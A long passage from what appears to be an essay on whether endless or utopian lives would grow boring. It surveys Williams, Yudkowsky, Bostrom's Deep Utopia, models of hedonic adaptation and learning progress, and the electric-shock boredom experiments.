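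In another paper, *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley argues that neither Williams nor his critic Timothy Chappell has firm grounds for his position, and suspects that the whole debate may be incoherent. There is also little evidence to draw on, because nobody has lived even 150 years. We can say much more about whether people could stay interested for an extra century than about whether they could stay interested forever.

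### Turning into someone else

The other half of the dilemma, that a changed person is not someone we have reason to want to be, has also drawn objections. 1000-Word Philosophy points out that toddlers have reason to become adults, even though they will want very different things as adults. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires.

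A better example than the toddler, who has few settled aims to lose, might be a woman of seventy who loves birdwatching but would have found it absurd at twenty. At twenty she had no particular reason to look forward to birdwatching, but it would be strange to say she had no reason to want to reach seventy. If someone's interests can change this much in fifty years while she remains the same person, an immortal could probably go on replacing theirs. This answers Williams when the change is slow and grows out of the person's own life, but it doesn't settle what to think of an AI that replaces someone's interests overnight because the old ones had run out.

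### Whether novelty is good in itself

Technology might solve the problem of boredom faster than centuries of new hobbies would. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post on LessWrong, describes a future in which people remove boredom from their lives once further progress brings them little benefit. If boredom is only an unpleasant feeling, removing it seems as sensible as curing a headache.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, with sympathy and consciousness, among the few qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He doesn't want people to get bored with everything that repeats. Breathing repeats, and so does changing one's mind in response to evidence, but it would be a mistake to get bored with evidence and believe anonymous internet posts instead. He thinks novelty matters at a middle level of detail, in activities that can teach people something they didn't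 already know. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever wouldn't provide that kind of novelty, even if the pixels were a slightly different color each time.

Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent being would want novelty, even though trying new things is a way to find better ones. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would do a lot of research at first, when better methods were easy to find. As improvements became harder to find, it would do less research, and eventually it would just repeat the best method it knew. Similarly, aliens without our kind of boredom might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for as long as their civilization lasted. Yudkowsky concludes that we evolved boredom because it made us explore, but that we now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

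The paperclip machine shows that an agent can do without a taste for novelty, but not that human beings value novelty for itself. For that, Yudkowsky relies on readers sharing his reaction to the aliens. Many probably do, since the aliens are having a wonderful time and it still looks like a waste. If people would keep that reaction after more thought, an AI following CEV should not simply cure their boredom with a drug. But it would then need to find them enough novelty, which is harder. (How much there is to find is partly a question for mathematics.)

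The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this might be Yudkowsky's concept of boredom and not the human one. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a regular promotion, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

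One commenter replied that these people's lives probably change more from year to year than it seems from a distance, and that they would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable. The same commenter suggested that people may value novelty when they think about life in general without seeking it from day to day. This is possible, but it makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to test, because neither someone's habits nor their contentment would count against it. A later commenter accepted that some people can enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart while others need each new Final Fantasy, and was mainly concerned with whether the second group should get to use much more energy for its fun.

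Hanson's point weakens the habituation argument at least as much as it weakens Yudkowsky's position. If many people are content to repeat what works, they don't need altered brains to enjoy a utopia. But Hanson thinks they also enjoy status, and no AI can give everyone more status than everyone else. Disagreement about novelty may not matter much for CEV, since the AI could let people choose different amounts of it.

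### *Deep Utopia* and boredom that nobody feels

Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is best known for warning about superintelligence, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he assumes that things have gone well. He describes a "solved world" where technology can do practically anything, no practical task needs human effort, and human nature, including emotion, is fully malleable.

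He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still garden, exercise and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical purpose. As the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book, tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit new skills directly into their brains.

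People in this world could switch off the feeling of boredom whenever they liked. According to Calum Chace, who writes about AI and reviewed Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks they could abolish boredom but not boringness. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his mind to delight in making table legs on a lathe. Peer has made 162,329 of them and looks forward to reaching 200,000, so his life is extremely monotonous even though he isn't bored.

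The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia* (2024), points out that this limits how bad things can get. At worst, people live in perfect bliss forever, and technology can add a feeling of deep meaning if they want it. The remaining worry is that their feelings might be, in his words, "objectively wrong". That is a real worry for people who care about it, but it is very different from the claim that heaven would become boring.

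Bostrom uses "interestingness" for the value that Peer's life lacks. He thinks we may prize it because our ancestors learned more when they sought out new and varied challenges, and that we came to want such challenges for their own sake. Yudkowsky gives a similar account. Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall below even that of history's stagnant periods, because the most important discoveries can only be made once.

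This forecast is less bleak than it sounds, because a discovery that is old to civilization can still be new to the person learning it. Within a single life, most of the decline in the rate of novelty happens early. Bostrom says his lectures will probably never interest his listeners as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Hardly anyone thinks this makes adult life a disaster. Adults learn more slowly in percentage terms, but they can understand things that no baby could.

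Some of Bostrom's suggestions would make novelty last longer. In a 2025 interview with Johnathan Bi, he said that people with very long lives might want to spread out the answers to the great questions, because ignorance could become scarce. They might save a mystery for a special occasion, like a rare bottle of champagne. In the book, he compares a life that has stopped growing to a kaleidoscope, where the rules are fixed but the patterns keep changing. He also questions how much novelty people need, since the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one a century earlier. This is Fischer's argument about repeatable pleasures, and it is as convincing here as it was against Williams.

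Another of Bostrom's suggestions is less convincing. Alexander reports that when people run short of art to appreciate, Bostrom would let them adjust their standards of interest a little, so that they notice finer and finer differences. Yudkowsky used nearly the same case as an example of failure. Aliens whose boredom disappeared whenever the pixels changed shade would, by our standards, be doing the same thing forever. If people change their standards far enough, they end up like Peer, who presumably finds each table leg fascinating in its own way. A small change may be harmless, since people who learn about wine also come to notice finer differences, but it is hard to say where the harm would begin.

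### Criticisms of Bostrom's answer

Bostrom also suggests ways to give people something to do, including what he calls artificial purpose. The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do. Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use someone's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, the winner might be whoever hadn't missed a training session for something like a funeral. This could well ruin weightlifting for spectators and champions, but it seems less of a problem for the many people who already run marathons with no chance of winning.

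Alexander most liked a passing remark about zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. He wonders what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. This would be particularly hard for an AI following CEV, because it is supposed to act on regret that it can foresee, but the climber went there because nobody would save her. Alexander also complains that Bostrom includes several pieces of fiction but none set in a deep utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one himself about people whose lives we would recognize as happy and meaningful. Stories may be a misleading test, however, because plots need trouble, and many good years would make dull novels.

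Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another. Bostrom argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. He also develops a theory that people can live meaningfully by loving and appreciating what is good, even if they produce nothing of value. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Without a way to compare these goods, we can't tell whether Peer is better off than a bored man who has led a varied life. Under CEV, this question would go to people's better-informed selves, which helps only if they agree or are willing to let each person choose.

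*Book review* (2024), on the Bayesian Investor blog, says Bostrom pays too much attention to the values of rich Western academics, most of which are adaptations to recent conditions. The reviewer expects to feel very differently about purpose after a few million years, and wonders why Bostrom says so little about Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to it. After reading the chapters on interestingness, the reviewer was still unsure which kind to value. The criticism of Bostrom's focus resembles Hanson's suspicion that Yudkowsky had mistaken his own taste for everyone's. Such doubts are a good reason not to build one theory of an interesting life into an AI.

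Chace doubts the premise that there will ever be a solved world, because every challenge we have met so far has revealed several new ones. If he is right, novelty will last much longer than Bostrom expects. But people might not have a part in finding it, since machines might answer the new questions.

Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work. If "work" means paid employment, Bostrom reasonably answers that we don't usually pity children or retired people for not having jobs. If it includes any serious effort, a utopia could have plenty of it. The objection is strongest if "work" means doing something that other people need, because deep redundancy would take that away. Even so, Bostrom told Bi that relationships are one of the more plausible places where purpose could survive. A robot might be better than a child's father at everything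 a parent does, but the child might still need her father because he is the one she wants.

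## Formal models of fading pleasure, boredom and the supply of novelty

The philosophers mostly argued about long lives without saying how pleasure fades, or how fast. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built models of this, which we can use to calculate whether a life of only good events must become dull, and whether adding bad events would help.

### Why evolution might make pleasure fade

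The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to help people compare options. Their example, in a 2005 draft of the paper, is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, who does whatever she expects will make her happiest. They assume that a brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, and that a person can't rank two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

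Suppose a fruit gatherer's feelings run from 0 to 10 and she can't notice a difference smaller than 0.1. If that scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 fruits, a tree with five more fruits than its neighbor feels only 0.05 better, so she can only choose between them at random. But if she usually gathers about 500 and the scale covers only 480 to 520, the same five fruits feel 1.25 better, and she chooses the right tree. Rayo and Becker compare this to an eye, whose pupil opens in the dark so that small differences in brightness are easier to see. In their model, the best design makes her as happy as possible if the harvest is at least what the best choice should yield on average, and as unhappy as possible if it is smaller.

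The benchmark has to move as conditions change. If good and bad fortune tend to last, yesterday's harvest may be the best guide to today's, and she is happy when she beats it. More generally, her happiness depends on how her harvest compares with the best available forecast. Only luck can make the two differ, so her expected happiness is the same in every period, however large the harvests become. Other people's harvests also help her judge how well she is doing, which would explain why people compare themselves with their neighbors. The effect of this comparison also fades, so a neighbor who has always been richer troubles her less than one who has just overtaken her.

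This is a good reason to expect some adaptation. It is also a problem for a utopia that relies on steady improvement, because any improvement people can forecast raises the benchmark. But only differences in the instrument's readings matter for ranking trees. It would rank them equally well if 0 were mild contentment and 10 were ecstasy, so the theory doesn't predict that people return to a neutral mood, let alone a bored one. Rayo and Becker add that their approach applies only to the extent that adaptations from the hunter-gatherer past are still part of human nature.

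### What simulated learners gain from discontent

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for a different advantage. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each program moved around a grid of squares where one square held food, worth 1, and a few held poison, worth −1. It learned from a "subjective" reward with up to three parts:

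subjective reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the program's current estimate of what the action is worth, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The second part represents habituation and the third represents comparison with a standard. The researchers searched for the best weights and judged each program by the actual reward it collected. These are the average totals on the smaller grid:

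| | Actual reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps, for example, in a corridor of four squares with food in the last one. A program that learns only from reward gets 0 in the first three squares, so nothing leads it to favor new squares over old ones, and it wanders. If the program instead compares its reward with an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square counts as −0.95. Squares it hasn't visited still have a value of 0, which is higher than that of any square it has visited, so it keeps moving until it finds the food.

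Habituation helps when the food moves. A program that learns from actual reward comes to value the food square at about 100, because that estimate includes all the future food predicted there. After the food moves, the estimate takes a long time to fall, and meanwhile the program stays in the empty square. With both habituation and comparison, the estimate settles at 1.04 and falls within a few steps after the food moves.

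Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a rough measure of momentary happiness. By that measure, the most successful programs tended to be moderately unhappy, while programs with very low aspirations were content and collected little. But discontent didn't always help. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach and eating it sent the program somewhere else, programs that used only comparison sometimes began to avoid the food because their estimates for the empty squares had sunk so low. In another test, the program chose repeatedly among ten options that were all good and nearly equal. Comparison brought no benefit (4,786 against 4,792 for actual reward alone) and left the program permanently dissatisfied.

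A utopia would probably be more like the ten good options than the grid with hidden food. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people should have high aspirations when they need to escape bad circumstances and lower them once things are going well. The simulations help explain why people might be restless, but also suggest that restlessness would do much less good in a utopia. The researchers caution that their programs couldn't adjust their own happiness and that their model doesn't clearly separate liking from wanting. They also say that future work should consider boredom.

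### Surprise cannot stay positive

The simplest model of fading pleasure assumes that people feel only prediction error, the difference between the reward they receive and the reward they expect. I​f V is the expected reward and r is the reward received, the surprise is r − V, and the expectation then moves part of the way toward what happened:

new V = V + a × (r − V)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. If a = 0.2 and someone used to a reward of 5 begins to receive 8 every period, the first surprise is 3. The expectation then rises to 5.6, so the next surprise is 2.4, and each one after that is 80% of the one before. After ten periods the surprise is 3 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.32, and after twenty it is about 0.03. This is the first premise of the habituation argument in its strongest form, because the feeling produced by a lasting improvement fades toward zero.

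Continual improvement can prevent this, at least in the simple model. If the reward rises by 0.1 every period, the surprise climbs again and settles at 0.5. The expectation then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 each period, as fast as the reward, and stays 0.5 behind it. But the reward has to keep rising forever, and the person has to keep failing to notice the trend. Someone who noticed it, like Rayo and Becker's forager, would expect the extra 0.1 and feel no surprise.

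The second premise is that only bad events can keep good ones pleasant. The model gives a definite answer to this, and the proof is short:

1. In each period, the change in V equals a times the surprise.
2. Adding up all the periods, the total change in V equals a times the total surprise. So the total surprise is the final V minus the starting V, divided by a.
3. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 10, and that V starts in that range. Each new V is a weighted average of the old V and the latest reward, so V never leaves the range.
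4. With a = 0.2, the total surprise can therefore never exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, however long the person lives. The average over T periods is at most 50/T, which is 0.05 after 1,000 periods and tends to zero.

The same limit applies to unpleasant surprise. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, so the average tends to zero whether they are steady, varied, random or cleverly arranged.

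If someone's rewards alternate between 8 and 2, her expectation also settles into a pattern, at about 4.67 before each good day and 5.33 before each bad one. Contrast keeps the good days delightful, because each one brings a surprise of 3.33 forever, but every bad day brings an equal disappointment. If pleasure is only surprise, she does no better on average than someone who gets 8 every day and has stopped noticing, and the horrible events in the LessWrong thread would add no pleasure overall.

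Rayo and Becker consider a similar trick, in which someone does badly on purpose to lower her future benchmark. This might work if the benchmark depends mechanically on her past results. However, their condition for it to be worthwhile can't hold if the weights on those results add up to no more than one and she values later happiness even slightly less than present happiness. If the benchmark instead depends on what she could have achieved, doing badly on purpose doesn't lower it.

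Good timing can still spread a fixed amount of pleasure more evenly. A rise from 5 to 8 always yields a total surprise of 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15, whether it comes in one jump or in thirty small steps. The jump gives most of that surprise in the first few periods, while the steps give up to 0.5 per period. A utopia that improved gradually would keep people pleased for longer, though not forever.

The result depends on treating good and bad news alike, which people may not do. If bad surprises hurt twice as much as good ones please, the alternating life is much worse than the steady one. The more elaborate model in *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* (Rusk, 2022) is built from prediction errors and reproduces both adaptation and the stronger pull of unpleasant emotions. Someone whose expectations adjusted twice as fast after bad news as after good would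 instead get twice as much pleasant surprise as unpleasant from the alternating life, and the bad days might then be worth having. So the second premise could be true for people who get over bad news unusually fast, but it doesn't follow from habituation alone.

### If the level of reward also counts

Few people would accept that only surprise matters. A warm bed on a cold night is pleasant even for someone who has slept in it for years. We can add this to the model by letting people feel the level of reward as well, with a weight of, say, 0.3:

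feeling = surprise + 0.3 × r

With a steady reward of 5, the feeling is 1.5. When the reward jumps to 8, the feeling jumps to 5.4, with 3 from surprise and 2.4 from the level of the reward. As the surprise fades, the feeling sinks toward 2.4, which leaves a permanent gain of 0.9. An observer who watched the feeling fall from 5.4 to 2.4 could easily conclude that the person had got used to her good fortune, and miss that the feeling was still 60% above where it started.

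Bad events now lower the average feeling. The average surprise still tends to zero, so the long-run average feeling is 0.3 times the average reward. The alternating life has an average reward of 5 and an average feeling of 1.5, compared with 2.4 for the steady life at 8. The best schedule is the one with the most reward, so there is no reason to include anything horrible.

The weight of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the case against utopia depends heavily on the weight's true value. If it is zero, heaven and Earth feel the same in the long run, but if it is at all positive, heaven is better and stays better. Whether the weight is zero for real people is an empirical question.

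### Testing the idea on people

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested a model of this kind on 26 people in a brain scanner. Each made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. The model that fitted best was:

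happiness = constant + w₁ × (sure rewards) + w₂ × (expected values of chosen gambles) + w₃ × (prediction errors)

Each term is a sum over past trials, and an event's influence shrinks with each later trial, on average to 61% of its previous value. A pound won five trials earlier therefore had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. The model accounted for about 47% of the variation in people's ratings. An outcome of £0 lowered happiness if the alternative was winning £2, but raised it if the alternative was losing £2.

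Two further experiments, with 22 and 21 people, gave similar results. In one, the researchers hid the outcomes of about half the gambles, and promising gambles made people happier even when they never saw the result. The same pattern appeared when 18,420 people played a shorter version on their phones. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), which mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

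Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. The people in the scanner started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, yet their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 100, a change that could be due to chance. This result is about money that people had already won, so it is weaker support for the habituation argument than it may seem. Utopia would offer a continuing supply of good things. If someone received the same sure reward on every trial, the first term of the fitted equation would build up to about 2.6 times the effect of a single reward and stay there. This resembles the lasting gain in the model with a weight on level.

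We shouldn't make too much of that either, because the experiment had fixed rules and lasted only 150 trials. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that if rewards changed permanently, people's expectations would keep adjusting, as theories of adaptation predict. The experiment shows that surprise affects happiness from minute to minute, but not how much of the happiness from an improvement remains after ten years.

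Their equation also suggests that an AI could create contrast by frightening people without harming them. If an airline warns passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay, the model predicts the average passenger will be happier overall than with no delay at all. An AI might similarly arrange a false alarm before every pleasant evening. But this would work only while people believed the warnings. Once their expectations were accurate again, the average surprise would return to zero.

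In the first task, larger rewards also meant larger surprises. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) later used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to how likely it was. People had to learn which option was more likely to pay. Their happiness followed their surprise at whether they won, which helped them learn this, rather than their surprise at the amount, which didn't.

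This finding counts against the idea that the level of reward always matters, at least for small sums of money. The proof about average surprise still applies, because surprises about winning and losing cancel out once people know the odds. But the finding suggests that people enjoy rewards partly for what they learn from them.

### Boredom as a different signal

None of these models includes boredom. Models of boredom instead start from the problem of when to stop doing one thing and try another.

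Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom signals the value of exploring. In their account, an activity is worth its ordinary reward plus the value of the information it provides, since what people learn today can improve their choices later. Once they have mastered a task, it has little left to teach them. The reward may be as good as ever, but the cost of not doing something else has risen, and they feel this cost as boredom. (Fatigue, in the same theory, signals the value of stopping to think over what one already knows.)

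Agrawal and colleagues take one rough measure of the value of information from computer science. It is the square root of 2 ln(n)/nᵢ, where n is the number of times a person has chosen any activity and nᵢ is the number of times she has chosen this one. Suppose that over 100 evenings a woman has played chess 90 times and the guitar 10 times. The information bonus is about 0.32 for chess and 0.96 for the guitar. If she values the enjoyment of an evening of chess at 1 and an evening of guitar at 0.5, adding the bonuses gives totals of 1.32 and 1.46. The guitar has the higher total, so she is bored with chess even though she still enjoys it twice as much. After four more evenings with the guitar, its bonus has dropped enough for chess to have the higher total again.

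To enjoy chess again, she only needs something else worth doing. Nothing bad has to happen to her, and a utopia can provide other worthwhile activities much more easily than tolerable disasters. It helps if these alternatives change over time. Agrawal and colleagues describe a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and another whose reward rises or falls by 1 at random each turn, so someone who checked it a while ago can't be sure what it gives now.

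In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010) goes further and makes learning itself a source of reward. He imagines a learner that keeps a record of everything it has experienced and a model that summarizes the record. The better the model, the fewer bits it takes to describe the record. His measure of fun can be written as:

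fun = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the improved model

Both models have to describe the same record, so easier data alone can't produce an improvement. This is a form of learning progress, the rate at which someone's predictions or skills improve.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a learner in a room full of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box produces random noise. The noise is always unpredictable, but the learner soon ignores the blue boxes because there is nothing to learn from them. Patterns it already knows are equally dull, so its best policy is to open the next red box. By this measure, a utopia could not stay interesting just by being unpredictable.

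Learning progress can continue while surprise at reward is zero. Suppose a man's income, food and health never change. He takes up a new skill with an initial error of 10, which falls by 20% with each session, so his progress in the first four sessions is 2, 1.6, 1.28 and about 1.02. If he switches to an equally hard new skill every four sessions, he averages about 1.48 units of progress per session for as long as he can find new skills, and he needs no setback in his circumstances to do so.

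The arithmetic is close to the proof about surprise, and so is the limit. However long he practices one skill, his total progress can't exceed the 10 units of error that he started with. Any single activity must become boring by this measure. The difference is that learning French doesn't create an equal amount of ignorance about something else, whereas every rise in expectation makes it easier to be disappointed. Progress in different skills simply adds up. (Forgetting would subtract from it.)

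The two theories disagree about someone who has learned everything. On the measure that Agrawal and colleagues borrow, the value of information shrinks for every activity if the world is stable and has few activities. After 10,000 evenings divided equally between chess and the guitar, each bonus is about 0.06. The woman would play chess every night without getting bored, because no other activity would be worth more to her. She would resemble Yudkowsky's paperclip machine in this respect. On Schmidhuber's theory, she would have no fun left, though she could still enjoy ordinary rewards such as dinner. People seem to be somewhere in between, since many are happy to repeat favorite activities but few would like to do only that. Under both theories, a utopia can put off the problem for as long as it has new things to learn.

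### How long new problems will last

Yudkowsky discussed the supply of novelty in *Complex Novelty* (2008), one of a series of posts on what he calls Fun Theory. He was horrified by Peer, the character in *Permutation City* who makes table legs. Peer had already written hundreds of comic operas, made discoveries in higher mathematics and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Yudkowsky took his turn to table legs to mean that he had run out of better things to do, and asked whether that could happen.

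He begins with the case for pessimism. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn several deep ideas by solving one, for example that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. A second scrambled cube is still a challenge but teaches much less, and even a four-dimensional version is unlikely to provide ideas as basic as the first did. Learning is fun, but it uses up the supply of new ideas that make it fun, so clever people, who learn faster, should run out sooner.

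He answers that learning also brings new problems within reach. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore a person, but it will never enjoy understanding a Rubik's Cube. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As people learn, some problems become too easy, while others go from impossible to merely very difficult. Somebody who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the cube's moves.

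The argument depends on whether the number of enjoyable problems or the speed of learning grows faster as a mind gets larger. A mind that can store N bits can represent about 2ᴺ different problems, but most of them are dull or teach the same lesson as others. Yudkowsky cautiously supposes that the number of enjoyable problems grows only as N². If learning speed grows in proportion to N, doubling the size of a mind gives it four times as many enjoyable problems and doubles the speed at which it uses them up, so they last twice as long. If learning speed grew as N³, they would last half as long. Nobody knows the real rates, but the comparison between humans and chimpanzees favors Yudkowsky.

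Yudkowsky also looks for a supply of insights that could never run out, and finds a possible source in the Busy Beaver problem. The problem is to find the longest time that a computer program of a given size can run, counting only programs that eventually stop. No single program can solve this for every size, which suggests that larger programs keep doing things that no summary of the smaller ones covers. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and admits that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger programs. This is a serious gap in the argument, because an endless supply of new facts needn't stay interesting. One commenter couldn't see how solving yet another random mathematical problem was better than making another table leg.

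The same commenter argued that if people could copy insights from one brain to another, learning them slowly would be a pretense, and only insights new to everybody would be fun. The supply of those insights would then have to be divided among the whole population. Learning-progress theories don't require an insight to be new to everybody, since they measure what is new to the learner.

Other readers thought Yudkowsky had overemphasized learning. One asked whether he would refuse to make even the four legs needed for a table. Another thought Peer hadn't run out of challenges in the novel, because software he had set up chose his hobbies at random. If so, Peer's taste for table legs is a warning about how he modified his own mind, not evidence that interesting problems run out.

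### Steady growth and compound growth

Even an endless supply of novelty might not be enough if people needed each year to be better than the last by a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky, who did some calculations on this in 2009, pointed out that people often notice a change only when it is at least a certain fraction of what was there before. For example, an extra candle is obvious in a dark room but invisible in a bright one. If pleasure works like this, people might need compound growth to keep noticing that life is improving.

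He began with a joke about somebody who wants an orgasm every year that is 10% better than any they have had before. If each one needs proportionally more of the brain's chemical messengers, in less than 1,200 years the mass of these chemicals would collapse into a black hole. Representing pleasure as a number in a computer would help a little, but within 7,500 years the number would be too large for the standard 64-bit format.

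In his more serious calculation, he assumes that enjoyment grows as the cube of the size of a person's brain, and that people want an improvement of 2% a year. The brain then has to become ten times larger about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so one person would use it up in about 28,000 years. That figure assumes the brain starts as a single atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves about 19,000 years, or about 15,000 if ten billion people share the universe. The speed of light would stop them from reaching most of it in that time.

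Steady growth is different. Suppose that life has to improve by 1% per period for 1,000 periods. If each improvement is 1% of the starting level, life must end up 11 times as good as it began. If each is 1% of the level already reached, life must end up 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as good. After 2,000 periods, the figures are 21 and about 440 million.

Yudkowsky thought that, under many theories of cosmology, people who could manage with linear growth might last until the end of the universe. If the size of each mind and the number of minds both grow linearly, the total grows as the square of time. He thought physics would allow growth as fast as the cube of time, since a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light fills a sphere. A commenter objected that the amount of information a sphere can hold grows only with the square of its radius. If that is right, the total in Yudkowsky's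 scenario would still just about fit within the limit.

Yudkowsky generally preferred changing surroundings to changing minds, but he said he would delete a genetic set point for happiness without hesitation. One reader objected that a low set point made them creative, and wanted to keep it.

The surprise model explains why compound growth seems necessary to some people. If feelings depend only on percentage improvements, anything less than compound growth eventually feels like no improvement. But this assumes the most pessimistic version of the first premise. If people get even a small lasting benefit from how good their lives are, they don't need endless improvement to stay better off than they are today.

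Staying interested requires even less. A person who wants to keep learning needs different problems, but they don't have to be bigger or better each time. Austad estimated that people who never age would live 5,775 years on average. Someone who took up a new pursuit every month for that long would need 69,300 of them, which would not require the resources of a galaxy.

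## Laboratory experiments on boredom and repeated pleasures

A new pursuit every month would keep people interested only if changing activities restores their interest. Psychologists can test this for small pleasures by giving people something pleasant until they start to tire of it, then trying a break, a substitute or a week without it. They have also bored people on purpose to find out what causes boredom and what people will do to escape it.

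### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

One well-known experiment seems to support the LessWrong commenter who thought a perfect place would need horrible events. In *Just Think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left students alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one of the 11 studies, the students could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock, which they had all felt beforehand. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

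Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something than nothing, even if that something is unpleasant. But few people imagine a utopia with nothing to do. In another of their studies, 15 students sat at home with their thoughts while 15 others read, listened to music or browsed the web. On a nine-point scale of enjoyment, those left with their thoughts averaged 3.20 and the others averaged 6.87. The gap is about 1.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). That is very large for a psychology experiment, though with only 30 people the true gap could be much smaller. Neither study offered a choice between a shock and an activity such as reading.

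The preference for doing something is also common outside the United States. Buttrick and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Consistency and Relativity in the Enjoyment of Thinking Versus Doing*, repeated the comparison with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people given something to do enjoyed themselves more than those asked to think. People who meditated or were more open to new experiences tended to enjoy thinking more than others did.

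It is less clear why the students shocked themselves. In *Is Thinking Really Aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) pointed out that 57% of the 42 students never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. The students had rated the shock 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so they didn't find it very unpleasant. When the researchers asked the 18 who had pressed the button why, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock and four mentioned boredom. Fox and colleagues also noted that the middle of the enjoyment scale meant "somewhat enjoyable", and that the average rating in most of the studies was close to it. They added that many people would try to stop if they were made to eat chocolate for 12 minutes without a pause, but this wouldn't show that chocolate is unpleasant.

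Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would You Fund This Movie?*, replied that the students already knew what the shock felt like, and that people often don't know the real reasons for what they do. They also pointed out that 32% to 54% of participants, depending on the study, admitted breaking the rules by doing something else, such as using their phones.

In *Motivations Underlying Self-Infliction of Pain During Thinking for Pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the explanations in four experiments with 254 people in Germany. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, people could choose a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves at least once and most tried every kind, whereas people who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts should have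 stuck to the weakest. In the third, one button gave no shock, but 30 of 34 people still shocked themselves. In the fourth, helping people to think pleasant thoughts made no clear difference.

Eder and colleagues think the main motive was curiosity. In the experiments where they recorded timing, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes, which fits curiosity better than slowly building boredom. Their second experiment is weaker evidence for curiosity. In it, 59 people felt every kind of shock beforehand, and 80% went on to shock themselves, compared with 89% in the first experiment. With groups this small, that difference could be chance. Boredom may also have played some part, since people who were more bored in the first experiment gave themselves more shocks.

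On either explanation, the shocks are poor evidence that people need suffering. The participants wanted something to do, and shocking themselves was the only activity available. No one tested whether a shock made later pleasures more enjoyable, which the second premise of the habituation argument would predict.

### Easy rewards and nothing to learn

A dull utopia would presumably be more like a game that nobody can lose than like an empty room. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, came close to testing whether people find such a game boring. They asked 25 Princeton students to guess numbers generated by a virtual machine, with more points for closer guesses. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, the machine picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random. In the rest, the screen showed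 the answer before the students guessed, so they could score perfectly without learning anything.

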